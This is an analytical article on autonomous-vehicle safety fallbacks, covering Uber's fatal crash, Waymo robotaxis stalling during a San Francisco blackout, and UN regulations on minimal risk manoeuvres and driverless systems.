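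The delay, like SMIRK's priority on preventing needless braking, is defensible only if the driver is watching. The NTSB concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier.

### The checks that Uber had removed

The Volvo came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber deactivated while its own system was driving. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber said the factory systems and its own were not compatible at the time. Two systems that can both command the brakes may indeed interfere with each other. But Uber did not replace everything the factory systems could do, and the NTSB found that this had removed a layer of redundancy.

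The factory system is the most obvious of the checks that could have acted, because it existed and was independent of Uber's classification software. The NTSB found added risk, but it did not find that the Volvo's brakes would have saved this pedestrian.

A second possibility is a check that uses only positions and speeds, like the monitors on planned motion described earlier. Uber's car had the necessary measurements for more than five seconds. A check that kept the object's history and ignored its label could have calculated that something was moving towards the car's path. It would have shared sensors with the main system, but the sensors worked in this case. Unnecessary braking is a harder problem, and the crash data can't be used to estimate how often the check would have braked for people who were about to stop at the kerb.

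Uber relied on the operator as the check. She had a television programme streaming on her phone and looked down towards it from about 6 s to about 1 s before impact. She began to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the woman. The NTSB determined that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity.

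The NTSB also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely reviewed the footage. Less than five months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). Instructions required the operator to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake for hours, on a loop she already knew.

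After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when braking can only soften an impact. It re-enabled the Volvo's functions, put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's developers knew which case they had to solve.

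### Waymo: thousands of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but may occasionally send a request to a remote employee to confirm that their choice is safe. Waymo introduced these "confirmation checks" as a precaution when its fleet was small.

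Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Early on, they mostly drove on without help, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening they were meeting so many dark junctions that their requests for help overloaded the remote staff, and each car waited in place for an answer. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

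More than 1,500 robotaxis were immobile for two minutes or more, according to figures from a March 2026 city hearing reported in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), although that number may count stops rather than separate cars. Waymo knew of 62 cases in which its own roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a car, and two in which first responders had to move one by hand. At the time of the hearing, it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

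### Why the queue grew so fast

Seventy operators can support thousands of cars if requests for help are rare and spread out over time, but a power cut causes many requests at once. The following numbers illustrate this, though all except the 70 operators are invented.

If 1,000 cars share the 70 operators and each answer takes 30 s, the operators can handle 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour on a normal day, the operators receive about 17 requests a minute, and no car waits long.

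Now the lights go out, and each car asks after every five minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars were moving, they would send 200 requests a minute. The backlog grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 140 a minute, which happens with 700 cars moving and 300 stopped. The average stop is then

stopped cars / answers per minute = 300 / 140 ≈ 2.1 minutes

If an unlit junction is harder to judge and each answer takes a minute, the operators can give only 70 answers a minute. At any moment, 650 cars are then stationary, and each stop lasts more than nine minutes, over four times as long as when an answer takes 30 seconds.

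Stanford CIS noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so somebody would have had to free particular cars first. Remote assistance that deals with each car separately is badly suited to this, because the next car in line for help may be stuck behind other stopped cars.

### When waiting becomes a hazard

Stopping at a junction to request help is cautious and causes little disruption when one car does it, but when hundreds do it during an emergency, they block emergency responders. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission in January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed first responders' vehicles in a "small number of instances".

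Waymo's second fallback, a telephone hotline for first responders, failed under the same load. San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A fire department official said that even when firefighters get through, the remote operator sometimes cannot move the car. A state law passed in 2024 requires operators of driverless cars, from 1 July 2026, to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

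Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although the decision to request confirmation was part of the software, and Waymo's main correction changes it by sending the cars information about regional outages. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo product director saying that cars which meet dark traffic lights in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

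Removing the requests will shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from a situation that Waymo used to consider doubtful. Waymo reported no incidents in the 7,000 crossings, which is some evidence that the cars can manage alone. However, people approved an unknown number of those crossings, so they do not measure how the cars perform without approval.

Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but could not say at the hearing how many people it had added. The fire and emergency departments wanted to send "avoid this area" notices directly to Waymo's software, but the company did not commit to allowing this. The problem also occurred outside San Francisco and without a power cut. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

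### Separating the errors

| | Cruise | Uber | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Lost track of the pedestrian after the first collision | Changed her class repeatedly and never predicted her path | No error established |
| Monitor | Detected the impact but put it on the wrong side of the car | Recognised the emergency 1.2 s before impact, then waited a second | Asked for confirmation at junctions the cars could probably handle |
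| Fallback | Pulled over when it should have stayed still | Slowed gradually, with an alert about 0.2 s before impact | Waited in the road |
| Human backup | Nobody in the car, and seven seconds for remote staff | An operator looking at a phone, and no second operator | Overloaded remote staff and hotline |

Some of these entries are debatable. Uber's "model error" covers both a learned classifier that changed its output and hand-written code that handled the change badly by resetting the tracking history. Parts of Cruise's collision subsystem may also have been learned, but redactions in the Exponent analysis hide how it worked internally. Waymo's requests count as false alarms only if the cars would have crossed safely without an answer.

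The human backup row is also the one where hindsight is most likely to distort judgment, because the Uber operator is easy to blame. The NTSB listed her inattention first among the causes of the crash, but Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly and had hardly checked whether she was doing it.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

None of these cars had to comply with United Nations rules, because the United States approves vehicles under a different system. The UN rules are still a useful comparison because they set numerical requirements for a fallback. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. It defines a minimal risk manoeuvre, the procedure that brings the car to a minimal risk condition when the driver does not take over.

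The system first has to ask the driver to take control. If the driver does not respond, the manoeuvre may begin no earlier than 10 s after the request, except that a severe failure of the system or the vehicle allows it to start immediately. The car then has to:

- slow down within its lane or, if it can no longer see the lane markings, follow a suitable path for the road and the surrounding traffic;
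- aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², apart from very short periods or a severe failure;
- switch on its hazard lights at the start;
- come to a standstill, unless the driver takes over first.

Braking for an imminent collision falls under separate rules for emergency manoeuvres, which allow more force.

The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised this to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 4 s and 35 m. At 130 km/h it needs 9 s and 163 m, after travelling 361 m during the 10 s allowed for the driver to take over. The system must therefore keep perceiving the road for 19 s and more than half a kilometre after it issues a takeover request. This is difficult if a failing camera caused the request, because the system must rely on its remaining sensors.

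Stopping in the lane with hazard lights on would complete this manoeuvre, and the stranded Waymo cars did roughly that. The rule makes sense for a single car whose driver has fallen asleep on a motorway, but it relies on a person in the seat who can eventually drive away, and a robotaxi has no such person.

### The new UN rules for driverless systems

The regulation on automated driving systems that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 is meant to cover driverless cars. It will be number 185 and is legally still a draft. The objection period in the UN notice ends in late January 2027, and the regulation would enter into force at once unless enough countries object. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International expected it to enter into force "in around a month" from the vote, which does not match the UN notice. The confusion may come from a parallel text, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for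 ADS* explains that the forum also adopted a global technical regulation on the same subject, which has its own procedure.

The new regulation takes a different approach from Regulation 157. According to Connected Automated Driving, the manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover the fallback. A single braking limit and a single end state are unlikely to suit every driverless vehicle, from a motorway lorry to a city taxi, so the draft guidance lists several places where a car might end up. Descriptions of the exact fallback requirements from before June may be out of date, because the final edits amended those requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

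Assessors can use a safety case to question a fallback before anyone is hurt. They could have asked Cruise what the car does after a collision if it is unsure where the other party is. Cruise could have answered that the car stays where it is until a person has looked, without anyone having imagined a pedestrian thrown from another car. But this fallback needs a person who is free to look, and Waymo did not have enough people to do that for hundreds of cars at once on a night like 20 December.
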